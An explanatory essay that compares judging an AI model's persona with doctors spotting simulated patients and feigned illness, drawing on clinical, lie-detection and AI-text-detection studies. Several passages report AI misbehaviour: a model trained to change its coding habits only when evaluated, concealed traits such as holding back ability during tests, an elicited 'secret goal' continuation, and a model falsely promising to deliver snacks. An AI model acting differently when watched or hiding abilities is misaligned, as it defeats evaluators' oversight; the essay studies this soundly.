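# Can expert judges tell when an AI is performing a persona? Lessons from simulated patients and feigned illness

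## What does it mean for an AI to perform a persona, and why compare it with a simulated patient?

A language model is a program that produces text, and its persona is the character it presents in a conversation. People who evaluate these models have to decide how much to believe that character. Doctors face a related problem with patients. Since the 1960s, medical researchers have trained healthy people to act out illnesses, and in many studies they have checked whether the doctors noticed.

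For *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2021) sent 12 trained local people into community health centres in Xi'an, China. Some played a 50-year-old who had recently had chest pain, as if something heavy were pressing on the chest. None of them was ill. Similarly, an evaluator might ask a language model to describe itself, and the model might answer that it is calm and honest. This exchange is invented, but the answer is likely, because Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that "calm" was among the traits closest to the default character of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Both the doctor and the evaluator receive a fluent self-description that someone else may have scripted.

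### Where a persona comes from

In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers adjust a language model until it is very good at predicting what comes next in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. People wrote most of that text and much of it is about people, so predicting it well requires some grasp of who is speaking and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the same job. To write such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. The paper compares the model at this stage to an author who can write a great many characters.

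Post-training then concentrates on one of those characters. Developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust the model to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues propose that the model is still simulating a character after this, and that developers have mainly refined which character it is, though the researchers are unsure how complete this account is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a result that fits the account. A model was trained further using only third-person stories about human characters. The stories contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, yet the Assistant picked up traits from the characters it resembled.

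Models also draw on human source material when they talk about themselves. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how Claude, the company's own model, promised staff that it would bring them snacks itself, dressed in a navy blue blazer and red tie. The statement was false, but it is hard to see it as an ordinary lie, because the model was producing what a character like a human shopkeeper might well say.

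Instructions for a particular conversation come last. A company or researcher can place a "system prompt" before the dialogue that tells the model to answer as a tutor, a pirate or a patient with depression. Lu and colleagues studied what this does inside three open models, all well behind today's strongest. They assembled 275 roles, wrote five system prompts for each with another model's help, and asked every role the same 240 questions, including one about its view of people who take credit for others' work. They averaged the models' internal activity over the answers given in each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to sober ones, such as a reviewer or a consultant. The Assistant, when given no role, was close to the sober end. When the researchers pushed a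 model's activity away from that end, the model took on other identities more readily.

The default character has a measurable location, and a model can move away from it even without being told to. Lu and colleagues call this uninstructed movement persona drift. They found that emotionally vulnerable users often triggered it, as did requests that the model reflect on its own workings. The second trigger is awkward for an evaluator, because asking a model about itself is the obvious way to begin an interview.

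*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that researchers use the word "persona" loosely, and defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Under this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because they would behave the same way again in the same situation. A change of tone is therefore weak evidence that a model's persona has changed.

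Persona performance, more narrowly, means presenting a persona whose traits differ from how the same model behaves in other conditions. This definition leaves open whether a model has a self beneath its persona, but applying it requires evaluators to observe the model in more than one condition. A model that describes itself as calm and behaves calmly in every condition observed is not performing in this sense, even though developers trained it to be calm.

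### Three detection tasks

An evaluator who reads "I am calm and honest" might want to know any of three things, which discussions of AI often conflate.

The evaluator might want to know whether a machine wrote the sentence. Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game tests this by having a judge exchange written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then say which is which. The clinical counterpart is the simulated patient. A doctor in Xi'an who grew suspicious would have wondered whether the patient was real or a stand-in. A judge who correctly identifies the machine still doesn't know whether it is honest.

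The evaluator may instead already know that they are talking to a machine, and want to tell an assigned character from the model's usual behaviour. A model that responds calmly may do so with everybody, or a system prompt may have told it to be calm in this conversation. The clinical counterpart is a feigned disorder, where the clinician knows the patient is a real person but asks whether the symptoms are part of that person's ordinary life or put on for the occasion.

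In the remaining case, the model has a trait it does not show, such as a readiness to lie under pressure, or an ability it holds back during a test. This is like a patient concealing a disorder, such as a heavy drinker who tells the doctor he hardly touches alcohol. It seems the hardest of the three to detect, because the interview looks unremarkable and many different things could be missing from it.

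Marks and colleagues describe a harmless experiment by Hua and colleagues that shows how a model can behave differently when tested. The experimenters trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when the experimenters told it, or it could work out, that it was being tested. An evaluator who saw only the test results would have described its habits incorrectly.

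An observer can also make the opposite mistake and take an improvised character for a hidden trait. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, but wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, ending with the words "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", added a reminder to keep this quiet, and then gave a bland, helpful answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had given Claude such a goal. A machine obsessed with paperclips is a stock figure in stories about AI takeover, and the opening they wrote had more or less cast Claude as a villain.

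These pairings are based on the question the judge has to answer, not on how the performance is produced. Mechanically, a healthy person working from a memorized script is more like a model following a system prompt than like a machine passing for human. The clinical categories also overlap, because a simulated patient is feigning an illness. Rosen and Phillips (2004) used that overlap in *A Cautionary Lesson from Simulated Patients*. They complained that experts on feigned illness had ignored a large body of experiments in which doctors met simulated patients, and argued that those experiments bore directly on how far a court should trust what a doctor says about a patient's symptoms.

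### Standardized patients and the study of malingering

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, introduced the first simulated patient in 1963. The idea came partly from a real patient who had served as a test case in an examination for neurologists. When one candidate was hostile and rough, the patient took revenge by moving an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, Barrows coached a woman named Rose McWilliams to play "Patty Dugger", who had multiple sclerosis, paralysed legs and a blind eye. McWilliams also learned to portray the anxiety of the real patient on whom the part was based, and she recorded what each student did on a checklist. Other medical schools complained to the dean, and one comment read "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School".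 ASPE (2014), the association of educators who train these performers, says the method entered Canadian medical licensing in 1992 and the main American licensing examination in 2004. The terms are used in different ways, but in *The use of simulated patients in medical education*, Cleland, Abe and Rethans (2009) use "simulated" to stress likeness to a real patient and "standardized" for a patient who must also give the same presentation every time. Some schools hire professional actors and others use lay people, and Cleland and colleagues knew of no published evidence that either group does better. They also quote Barrows's 1987 definition, which requires a simulation so accurate that a skilled clinician cannot detect it. The definition makes this a requirement but doesn't show that real performers meet it, which has to be tested by experiment.

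Worry about feigned illness is far older. Galen, the Roman physician, described a man who faked colic to get out of a meeting. Feigning now means deliberately producing or exaggerating symptoms, whatever the motive, and malingering means feigning for an outside gain such as money or a lighter sentence. Concealment, which clinicians also call defensiveness or "faking good", means deliberately denying or playing down real symptoms or traits. One person can do both, exaggerating a back injury while hiding a drinking problem. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* describes the two usual ways of testing whether a questionnaire can detect feigning. In a simulation study, researchers ask people without a condition to fake it, and compare their answers with those of people who have it. In a known-group study, they use some other means, such as an existing test or diagnosis, to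 sort people into those who are feigning and those who aren't, then try the new measure on both groups. Simulation researchers know who is faking, but their volunteers have little to lose if they fail. Known-group researchers can study people with a real claim or trial ahead of them, but their sorting method may misidentify who was feigning.

### How to score a judge

Both designs try to secure ground truth, which is independent knowledge of which cases are performed. Su and colleagues had it in their Xi'an study because they had written the illnesses themselves. They sent unannounced standardized patients, who carried hidden recorders and did not identify themselves, to practising doctors who had agreed to take part about three months earlier. The study was designed to measure the quality of care, and spotting the performers was not part of the doctors' task. Because the researchers knew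 whether each visitor was portraying angina or asthma, they could calculate that doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 43% of visits to public centres and 49% of visits to private ones. To calculate such figures from ordinary consultations, researchers would first have to establish what each patient really had.

When a judge tries to spot a performance, each verdict has one of four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented and describe a doctor who sees 100 patients, 20 of whom are performers.

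| | Doctor flags the patient as a performer | Doctor accepts the patient as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient is performing** | Detected: 5 | Missed: 15 |
| **Patient is genuine** | Falsely flagged: 4 | Correctly accepted: 76 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are performed, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of performed cases that the judge flags, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine cases that the judge flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The arithmetic is the same for concealment, with people who are hiding something in the top row and people who aren't in the bottom row.

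A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. If 20 of 100 patients were acting, a doctor who accused all 100 would catch every performer but also wrongly accuse 80 sick people. Rosen and Phillips found 12 studies in which doctors could report suspected simulated patients. The doctors detected between none and a quarter of the simulated patients, but most of the studies gave only the detection rate, so a reader can't tell whether the doctors were perceptive or just suspicious of patients in general.

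Despite that gap, medicine has decades of experiments that scored trained professionals against a truth the researchers knew. Comparable experiments on AI are possible, and in one respect easier, because whoever writes the system prompt knows which character the model has been told to play. Lu and colleagues had this information for all 275 of their roles, but their judge was another language model, which had been given the role and graded how fully each answer expressed it. To test expert judgement as the medical studies did, an experimenter would have to withhold the system prompt from the judges, mix the assigned characters with the model's default one, and count false alarms as well as correct detections. Hidden traits take more work to test because the experimenter must first build a model that has the trait.

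## How often do doctors notice that a patient is an actor?

Researchers mostly send standardized patients to practising doctors to measure the quality of care, and a doctor who realizes the patient is an actor spoils the measurement. The researchers therefore take care to prevent detection, and their published detection rates depend on that preparation as well as on how observant the doctors are.

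### How an unannounced visit works

Preparation starts with choosing an illness that a healthy person can fake. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, rule out conditions that need visible physical signs, such as injuries and pregnancy. Tuberculosis works well because a performer with clear lungs can still be a plausible patient. Jessica King, a researcher at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, explains that anyone who reports coughing, night sweats and weight loss should get tested, whether or not the doctor can hear crackles in the chest.

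The researchers then write a script in which the actor gives most of the information only when asked. King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2023) sent actors to 227 private health facilities in Tanzania for their study *Does increased provider effort improve quality of care?* Those playing tuberculosis patients opened with "I have had a cough that is not getting better". If the clinician asked the right questions, the actors added that the cough had lasted three weeks, that a week of antibiotics had not helped, and that they were losing weight.

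Casting matters too. *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?* used eight healthy men in Senegal to play tuberculosis patients. The researchers chose very slim men without a "healthy glow", because the character was supposed to have lost weight, and rehearsed them for two weeks. The men did not try to fake a cough.

Training times vary widely. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, each performer had four hours of training on the character, three on scoring the clinic and the doctor, and a practice visit with a senior doctor. In *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, researchers in Pakistan chose members of the public over professional actors, trained 32 of them for two months and kept 23. Part of the training time is spent on memorization. The 45 professional actors in *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*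 had to stay in character while remembering which of 35 to 45 checklist items the doctor completed, then fill in the checklist after the visit.

The performers in *Measuring Quality Gaps in TB Screening in South Africa* used their own identities to lower the risk of detection. In *Fielding incognito standardised patients as 'known' patients in a controlled trial*, Maiburg, Rethans and colleagues (2004) had the harder task of getting performers to pass as people who had visited the practice before. They planted a record in each practice's filing system that combined the performer's real personal details with an invented medical history, and taught the performers what the inside of the building looked like.

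Doctors normally agree in advance to be visited by performers. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* calls this "in-principle consent", which means permission to send a performer without announcing the date. In Tanzania, King, Powell-Jackson and their team got written consent from each facility's manager one to four months ahead, without revealing which illnesses the performers would present. Every open facility they asked agreed. *Simulation-based education* warns that clinicians may still feel betrayed when they find out that a patient was a performer.

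The Tanzanian actors let staff prick their fingers for a malaria test but refused X-rays and blood draws from a vein. They bought the drugs the clinician prescribed, paid in cash, and filled in a questionnaire on a phone as soon as they left.

Researchers use different methods to find out whether anyone noticed the actor. King and colleagues telephoned the facility managers afterwards. *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices* asked pharmacists to telephone the researchers about any suspicious customer and give the date, the time and the drug dispensed, which let the researchers check whether the suspicion was correct. Both methods probably miss some suspicions, because a manager may never have met the patient and a busy pharmacist may not bother to report a vague doubt.

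### How many performers doctors catch

Rosen and Phillips single out one of their 12 studies because it includes a count of false alarms, which most of the others lack. *Identification of simulated patients by interns in a casualty setting* (Sanson-Fisher, Gordon and Saunders, 1988) describes work with 54 interns (doctors in their first stage of hospital training) at a large urban hospital. The interns saw performers among their genuine patients, and the performers complained of a cough, a headache or a frequent need to urinate. The researchers had asked the interns to note anyone who might be simulating and to report their suspicions at the end of each two-day period. Near the end of the internship, 32 of the interns repeated the exercise with the same complaints and different performers.

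| | Performers flagged | Genuine patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Start of year, "definitely" not genuine** | 12 of 152 (8%) | 8 of 328 (2%) |
| **Start of year, at least "probably"** | 36 of 152 (24%) | 37 of 328 (11%) |
| **End of year, "definitely" not genuine** | 10 of 81 (12%) | 2 of 149 (1%) |
| **End of year, at least "probably"** | 20 of 81 (25%) | 8 of 149 (5%) |
| **Both periods, "definitely" not genuine** | 22 of 233 (9%) | 10 of 477 (2%) |
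| **Both periods, at least "probably"** | 56 of 233 (24%) | 45 of 477 (9%) |

The totals come from Rosen and Phillips, and the start-of-year counts come from Sanson-Fisher and colleagues. The end-of-year figures are the totals minus the start-of-year counts. Two of the published percentages are slightly wrong. Rosen and Phillips report 10 of 477 as 2.3%, but it is 2.1%, and Sanson-Fisher and colleagues report 36 of 152 as 27%, but it is 24%.

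The interns were about four and a half times as likely to call a performer "definitely" false as they were to say it of a genuine patient, so they did better than guessing at random. Counting "probably" as well as "definitely" added 34 correct detections and 35 false accusations. Even by this looser standard, they missed three-quarters of the performers, although they were looking for them. About a third of the patients in this experiment were performers, and in a clinic with far fewer, most of the people flagged would be ill.

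A year of hospital work made little difference to how many actors the interns detected. They mistook fewer genuine patients for actors, 5% instead of 11% on the looser standard, but the 32 interns who returned may not have been typical of the original 54.

Sanson-Fisher and colleagues welcomed these results because they meant hospitals could use performers to assess care without doctors noticing. Rosen and Phillips took the same counts as a warning to courts. Both readings seem fair. If a performer can reliably pass as a patient, a doctor's belief that a patient is genuine is weak evidence.

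In other studies, detection rates range from zero to nearly half. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) sent four performers to each of 39 family doctors and reported no detections in *Assessment of the performance of general practitioners*, even though these doctors had fixed lists of patients and might have been expected to notice a stranger. The review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* covers three reports with detection rates of about 3%. King gives a rate of 5% for a study in Tanzania. Maiburg and colleagues tested trainee doctors with "known" patients, and the trainees detected the performer in 74 of 287 visits (26%).

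The highest detection rate comes from Kahan, Liu and colleagues (2004), in *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients*. They sent actors playing patients with drinking problems to 56 family medicine residents (doctors training in that specialty), who detected them on 45 of 104 visits, or 43%. This is well above the 25% maximum in Rosen and Phillips's review, and it shows that doctors can sometimes spot actors. They can do so when the performance has flaws they are in a position to see.

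These rates are hard to compare because researchers ask about suspicion in different ways, and many studies don't report a rate at all. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients (USPs)* (2025) covered 128 articles and found no information about detection in 48 of them. Only 62% of all the articles reported any measure of reliability or fidelity, which is roughly evidence that the performers did what they were trained to do. The reviewers want future researchers to report detection, training and assessment uniformly. Until they do, readers often can't tell whether a detection rate is low because the acting was good or because the researchers made it hard to report a doubt.

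### What gives a performer away

The residents in Kahan's study most often said they recognized performers by their background or behavior, for example because a performer came from a different social class than the clinic's usual patients or "did not act like a drinker". Inner-city clinics had higher detection rates than middle-class ones. Trainees in the study by Maiburg and colleagues mainly noticed flaws in the planted records, along with problems in the roles or the acting. In Tanzania, King found that rural health workers caught more performers than those in busy urban facilities, since outsiders are more obvious in rural places.

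Many of these clues take no medical knowledge to notice. A receptionist could spot an odd file or an unfamiliar face as well as a doctor could. Only "did not act like a drinker" is a judgement about the disorder itself, but it depends on the doctor's idea of how drinkers act. A real heavy drinker who was sober, well dressed and new to the area might have aroused the same suspicion.

These reasons do not include an unusually orderly account of the illness, which ought to be a little suspicious. Kwan and colleagues point out that many real patients describe their symptoms in a confusing way, whereas researchers train performers not to lead the doctor astray. Perhaps doctors don't notice the orderliness, or perhaps they appreciate it.

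Remote consultations remove many of the clues that doctors used to spot actors. For *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten people recruited from a college consulted doctors in China through telemedicine services, describing either hives or a child's diarrhoea, and saved screenshots of the consultations. No doctor voiced suspicion, so the researchers counted the detection rate as zero. This measure favours the performers, because it counts doctors who had doubts but kept quiet as fooled. Still, telemedicine is more like an interview with a language model than a clinic visit is, since the model's evaluator has no clothes, accent or waiting room to judge by. If doctors catch performers largely through such details, their detection rates may overstate how well a judge would do with the conversation alone.

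### Six actors at a trauma clinic

The interns saw patients with coughs and headaches, but another study tested specialists on the disorder they knew best. Rosen and Phillips describe how Hickling and colleagues used professional actors to see whether experienced clinicians could recognize feigned post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after a traffic accident. People with PTSD suffer for months or years after a terrifying event, with symptoms such as nightmares, intrusive memories and constant alertness. Clinicians can't observe a nightmare, so they have to rely heavily on what the patient reports.

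Psychologists and acting coaches trained six actors to feign PTSD. The researchers then covertly enrolled the actors in a treatment study at a clinic that specialized in assessing and treating the disorder. The clinicians accepted all six as genuine.

This result is striking, but the experiment was very small. If the clinicians could catch an actor one time in three, and the six cases were independent, the chance of missing all six would be two-thirds to the sixth power, or about 9%. Missing all six therefore makes a high detection rate unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The result also doesn't show how the clinicians would have treated a genuine patient with an unusual story, because a clinic that believed everybody would have missed all six actors too.

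Before treatment began, the researchers also gave the actors an emotional Stroop task, in which a person sees words in coloured ink and names the ink colour as quickly as possible, ignoring what the word means. Words related to something the person fears tend to hold their attention and delay the answer. The researchers compared the actors with six PTSD patients who were not involved in a lawsuit and six people without an anxiety disorder.

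The actors slowed down overall, much as the patients did, and this is easy to do on purpose. But the patients' delay also varied with the kind of word they were looking at. The actors could not imitate this pattern, which depended on how quickly each word caught a person's attention.

With six people in each group, this result is more a lead than a usable test, and a clinician couldn't judge one slow patient from a difference between group averages. But it suggests what to look for, because actors who had convinced the clinicians in person didn't reproduce the measurement's normal pattern, which was hard to fake. Someone evaluating a language model might similarly look for a pattern in its usual behaviour that the instructions for a character don't mention and that the model doesn't reproduce when playing that character.

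### Is one short visit a fair test?

The low detection rates partly reflect a sensible habit of trust, since a doctor who suspected every patient would be a bad one. Rosen and Phillips write that a treating doctor has good reasons to take complaints at face value, because doctor and patient have to work together. They ask for more caution only when the doctor gives evidence in a legal case. A doctor whose patient has described nightmares, for example, should testify only that the patient reports having them. Trust is a weaker explanation for the interns' results, because the researchers had asked them to look for performers.

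The other complaint is that family doctors often know their patients for years, and a story that holds up for ten minutes might not hold up over several months. Rosen and Phillips answer that no study has shown that repeated visits or a continuing relationship make feigned disorders easier to detect. They add that malingerers can misreport their symptoms consistently, and that people are not necessarily better at catching the lies of someone they know well.

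This answer only shifts the burden of proof, since no study had shown that repeated visits make no difference either. Fifteen years later, Kwan and colleagues still described the method as limited to one-time visits and not yet validated for a series of visits to the same doctor. The low detection rates are good evidence about first meetings, but much weaker evidence about what a doctor would notice after several visits.

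The visits that Maiburg and colleagues arranged come closest to a longer relationship, because the trainees had a file showing earlier visits. Those earlier visits had never happened, so the trainees had no memories to compare with the person in front of them. Imperfections in the files were among the main reasons they detected the actors. The longer history gave them more to check, which lends the complaint some support.

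Doctors had more to check with the actors than they would with a malingerer, because the researchers had to forge the actors' identities. A malingerer who visits the family doctor has a real address, a real file and a face the receptionist knows, and only the symptom is false. The flaws that exposed many of the actors would be missing, so the doctor would have only the patient's account and the results of any examination or test.

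## Does expertise make someone a better judge of performance?

Most of the doctors who failed to detect the actors were clinicians whose job was to treat people. Police officers, judges and psychologists who assess injury claims have more reason to think about deception. If experience teaches people to detect a performance, they should be good at it.

### People who meet liars at work

In *Who Can Catch a Liar?* (1991), the psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan showed about 500 people ten one-minute films of nurses. Each nurse described a pleasant nature film she said she was watching, but half were really watching gruesome medical footage, according to Science News' *Deception Detection*. The viewers included Secret Service agents, polygraph examiners, court judges and psychiatrists, and only the Secret Service agents as a group did better than chance at spotting the liars. Rosen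 and Phillips cite the experiment as evidence that mental health clinicians can't catch liars. They also quote Slovenko, who wrote about psychiatry and the law and said that a good poker player is probably a better judge of lying than a mental health professional.

A test of only ten films is short enough for some people to score well by luck. Someone who guessed every time would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so around 27 out of 500 guessers would look gifted. Luck doesn't easily explain a high average for a whole group, but it is a reason to be wary of individual high scores.

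*A Few Can Catch a Liar* (1999) reports high accuracy in three more groups, two from law enforcement and one of clinical psychologists, who watched videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. The researchers had picked groups with a special interest or skill in deception, so the result is weak evidence about psychologists in general. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone is reliably excellent at detecting lies. The psychologist Aldert Vrij told Science News that in his early findings "Nobody is 80 percent overall", while other researchers believe they have found such people.

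The largest body of evidence supports the sceptics. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments with 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements by strangers, half of which were lies. Most statements lasted less than a minute. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged about 48% of the lies but also 39% of the true statements. The interns who looked for simulated patients were more cautious, and they were somewhat better at telling simulated patients from real ones than these judges were at telling lies from true statements.

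In 19 studies, experts and non-experts judged whether the same statements were lies. "Expert" meant someone whose job involves exposure to lies, such as a detective, a judge, a psychiatrist or an auditor. The experts did 0.025 standard deviations worse, which is effectively no difference. The 95% confidence interval allowed for an expert advantage of at most 0.055 standard deviations, so a worthwhile average advantage is unlikely. Bond and DePaulo suspect that the occasional score of 70% or more is mostly luck, because it tends to come from short tests and from only some of the judges.

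But these experiments are only partly relevant to personas. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which people role-played an imagined person in an imagined situation, which is the closest human equivalent of a model following a system prompt. Their 54% figure measures how well strangers judge short lies that people tell as themselves. A longer performance might contain more mistakes for a judge to find, or give the performer more time to convince the judge.

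### Neuropsychologists and faked brain damage

A neuropsychologist uses tests of memory, attention and reasoning to work out how an injury has affected someone's brain. Because the results can decide a compensation claim, some people fail the tests on purpose. Faking an impairment is more like performing a persona than telling a short lie is, because the person has to keep up the act over many tasks.

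*Detection of Malingering on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices* (Isler, 1997) describes a study in which Heaton, Smith, Lehman and Vogt (1978) asked ten experienced neuropsychologists to identify fakers from test results. The judges had scores from an intelligence test, a personality questionnaire and the Halstead-Reitan battery, a standard set of tests for brain damage. They knew that half of the results came from people who were faking. Their accuracy ranged from chance to 20% above chance.

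Heaton's team then got better results from a formula, according to *Identification of Malingered Head Injury on the Halstead-Reitan Battery* (1996). To tell fakers from real patients, they used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates two groups. A formula fitted to a small number of people can look more accurate than it is, because it may pick up chance features of that sample. The 1996 study therefore repeated the work with 80 patients who had documented injuries and 80 volunteers told to fake severe deficits without being obvious. The two groups were matched on overall impairment, so that the researchers could compare the pattern of scores rather than their severity. If the separation holds up in new cases, the test results contained useful information that the neuropsychologists were not using.

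Experts did even worse with children's test profiles in Faust, Hart and Guilmette (1988). According to CLM, a trade magazine for the insurance-claims industry, none of the 42 neuropsychologists could identify the children who had been told to fake. The neuropsychologists were highly confident in their wrong conclusions. In related work that Isler describes, clinicians scored well below chance even after researchers told them that half of the profiles were fake, which means the fakers looked more genuine to them than the real patients did.

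Another study by Faust's group, also from 1988, makes it doubtful that more experienced experts would have done better. The group sent case summaries to neuropsychologists and asked whether each person had a brain disorder, where the damage was and what had caused it. Neither training nor experience correlated with accuracy. The main difference was that more experienced clinicians were more likely to diagnose a healthy person as abnormal.

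Other neuropsychologists objected strongly to these studies. McCaffrey and Lynch wrote in 1992 that the sweeping conclusions "unjustly malign the field". According to Isler, critics of the survey complained that the researchers chose respondents poorly, gave them tests that many would not have used, and left them no way to ask for more information. The last complaint seems the most important. A clinician with a puzzling result can normally give another test or telephone a relative, and someone who judges well with these options may judge badly from a few pages of scores.

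Psychologists did much better in a later study. Trueblood and Binder (1997) had 60 psychologists review test results from people whom clinicians had already identified as malingerers, and the error rate ranged from zero to 25% depending on the case. Isler thinks the improvement could be due to the different study design, greater awareness of malingering or better tests for detecting it. The choice of cases probably helped too, because malingerers who have been caught may be clumsier than those who go undetected.

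### Too trusting and too sure

The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review believed about 56% of the statements they heard, although nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. Researchers call this tendency truth bias. It is probably stronger in ordinary life, where nobody asks people to consider whether each remark is a lie.

Bond and DePaulo think a mistaken picture of liars is part of the explanation. People expect liars to be anxious and ashamed, but most liars have excused themselves in advance and feel little of either, so people believe them. Meanwhile, an honest person who is afraid of not being believed may look guilty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) analysed the cues that people associate with lying and found that judgements of deception correlated strongly (0.59) with an impression of incompetence. If evaluators judge language models the same way, they will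 tend to trust a model because it is fluent.

An evaluator who conducts an interview may also be more trusting than a colleague who reads the transcript. In five experiments, people rated their conversation partners as more truthful than outside observers did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Controlled comparisons found no significant difference in accuracy between partners and observers. Judges who read a transcript were more suspicious than those who watched and listened, but not significantly less accurate. This is mildly reassuring for evaluating language models, since a written conversation has no face or voice to study.

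Professional experience seems to reduce truth bias without improving accuracy. A more suspicious detective will catch more liars but also accuse more honest people. Across all the studies Bond and DePaulo analyzed, experts believed 52% of statements and non-experts 56%. After adjustment for differences between the studies, both groups were right about 53% or 54% of the time.

Truth bias also can't explain why Heaton's neuropsychologists had trouble telling the fake cases from the real ones, because they knew that half were fake.

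Overconfidence makes these errors harder to correct, because a clinician who feels as sure as Faust's 42 neuropsychologists did has little reason to give another test or telephone a relative. But confidence sometimes does predict accuracy. The interns were right in 22 of 32 cases (69%) when they called someone "definitely" false, compared with 34 of 69 (49%) when they said only "probably". Researchers can check whether a particular evaluator's confidence predicts accuracy by recording it with each verdict and later comparing it with whether the verdict was right.

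### What training and feedback can change

Training helps somewhat. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch et al., 2016) combined 30 controlled studies and found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation. Trained judges got better at recognizing lies but hardly any better at recognizing truths. Training people to examine what a speaker said worked better than training them to read body language, and feedback alone had only a small effect.

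Knowing how someone normally behaves also helps a little. In 21 comparisons that Bond and DePaulo collected, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who had not. Familiarity tended to make judges more trusting.

Research on where practice works helps explain why years of it don't do more. Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied experts' errors, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successful intuitions of people such as firefighters, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The situation must contain stable cues to what is true or what will happen next, and the person must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Someone who lacks either may still feel confident, so Kahneman and Klein advised against treating confidence as evidence of skill.

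Lies told face to face largely fail the first condition. Researchers have examined 158 behaviours as possible signs of lying, and most had no relation to it, while the rest were generally only weakly related. Even a detective who received perfect feedback for 20 years could still have little to learn from a stranger's manner. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* notes that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies, which the lack of reliable signs would also explain.

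The faked test results were different because they contained a pattern that the formula could detect, but clinicians lacked the feedback to learn it. Heaton's team built the formula from results already labelled as real or fake, and clinicians seldom get such labels. Isler cites Faust and Guilmette's argument that clinicians often don't know when they are wrong and so have few chances to improve. A clinician who is fooled by a malingerer remembers that person as a genuine patient. The truth may emerge much later, if at all, and someone other than the clinician may be the one who learns it. Bond and DePaulo mention a survey in which people said they had usually discovered lies days, weeks or months afterwards, through physical evidence or a third party.

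Slovenko's poker player has an advantage over a psychiatrist. Players often see each other's cards at the end of a hand, so they can find out within minutes whether a confident bet was a bluff. A psychiatrist might wait years to find out whether a patient was feigning illness, or might never find out.

### People who recognize machine writing

Both conditions can hold, for example, when people try to recognize text from a language model, and some people are extremely good at it. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had a language model write another article with the same title and subtitle as each one. They then hired freelancers to say which articles a person had written, how sure they were and why.

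Nine people judged the first 60 articles. Their results depended on how they used language models in daily life:

| | Machine articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four who didn't use models for writing** | 57% | about 52% | 4.0 |
| **Five who often used models for writing** | 93% | about 3% | 4.4 |

The first group performed close to chance but was nearly as confident as the second group, the frequent users. The first group treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. The frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and also noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings.

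Russell and colleagues tested the five frequent users in four more rounds, which included text from other models, text paraphrased by a model and text from a model instructed to sound more human. By majority vote, the five misjudged one article out of 300, mistaking a machine-written article for human work. The researchers gave them no training and no feedback on their mistakes.

Five people are a small sample, but the way the researchers found them makes the result more convincing. They noticed the first person because of a high score, then looked for four others with similar backgrounds, and all four also scored well. If they had tested hundreds of people and kept the best five, luck would be a much more likely explanation.

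The vote also hid some large individual failures. One of the five detected only 17% of the articles from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time, and none of those it had produced under instructions to sound human. This person relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author. Another, who had never used Anthropic's Claude and relied on a list of typical AI words, missed a fifth of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in the same round. Three others who were new to Claude detected nearly all of its articles, so experience with one model sometimes transfers to another.

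A majority vote works well when most members of the panel are accurate and make different mistakes, but it doesn't help much when the judges are weak. If five independent people were each right 54% of the time, the average for people judging whether someone is lying, their majority would be right only about 57% of the time.

These readers did so well because their situation met Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The models' writing had stable patterns, and people who edit machine-written text every day know where it came from, so they constantly see labelled examples, as Heaton's team did when they built their formula. The cues may not stay stable for long, though. All the models in the study date from 2024, and a reader who learned their characteristic words would have to check whether newer models still use them.

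### Who counts as an expert on a persona?

The frequent users judged only whether a machine wrote the text, which someone evaluating an AI's persona already knows. The word "crucial" could appear just as easily in the model's usual voice as in the character's. Russell and colleagues did not test whether their readers could tell the two voices apart.

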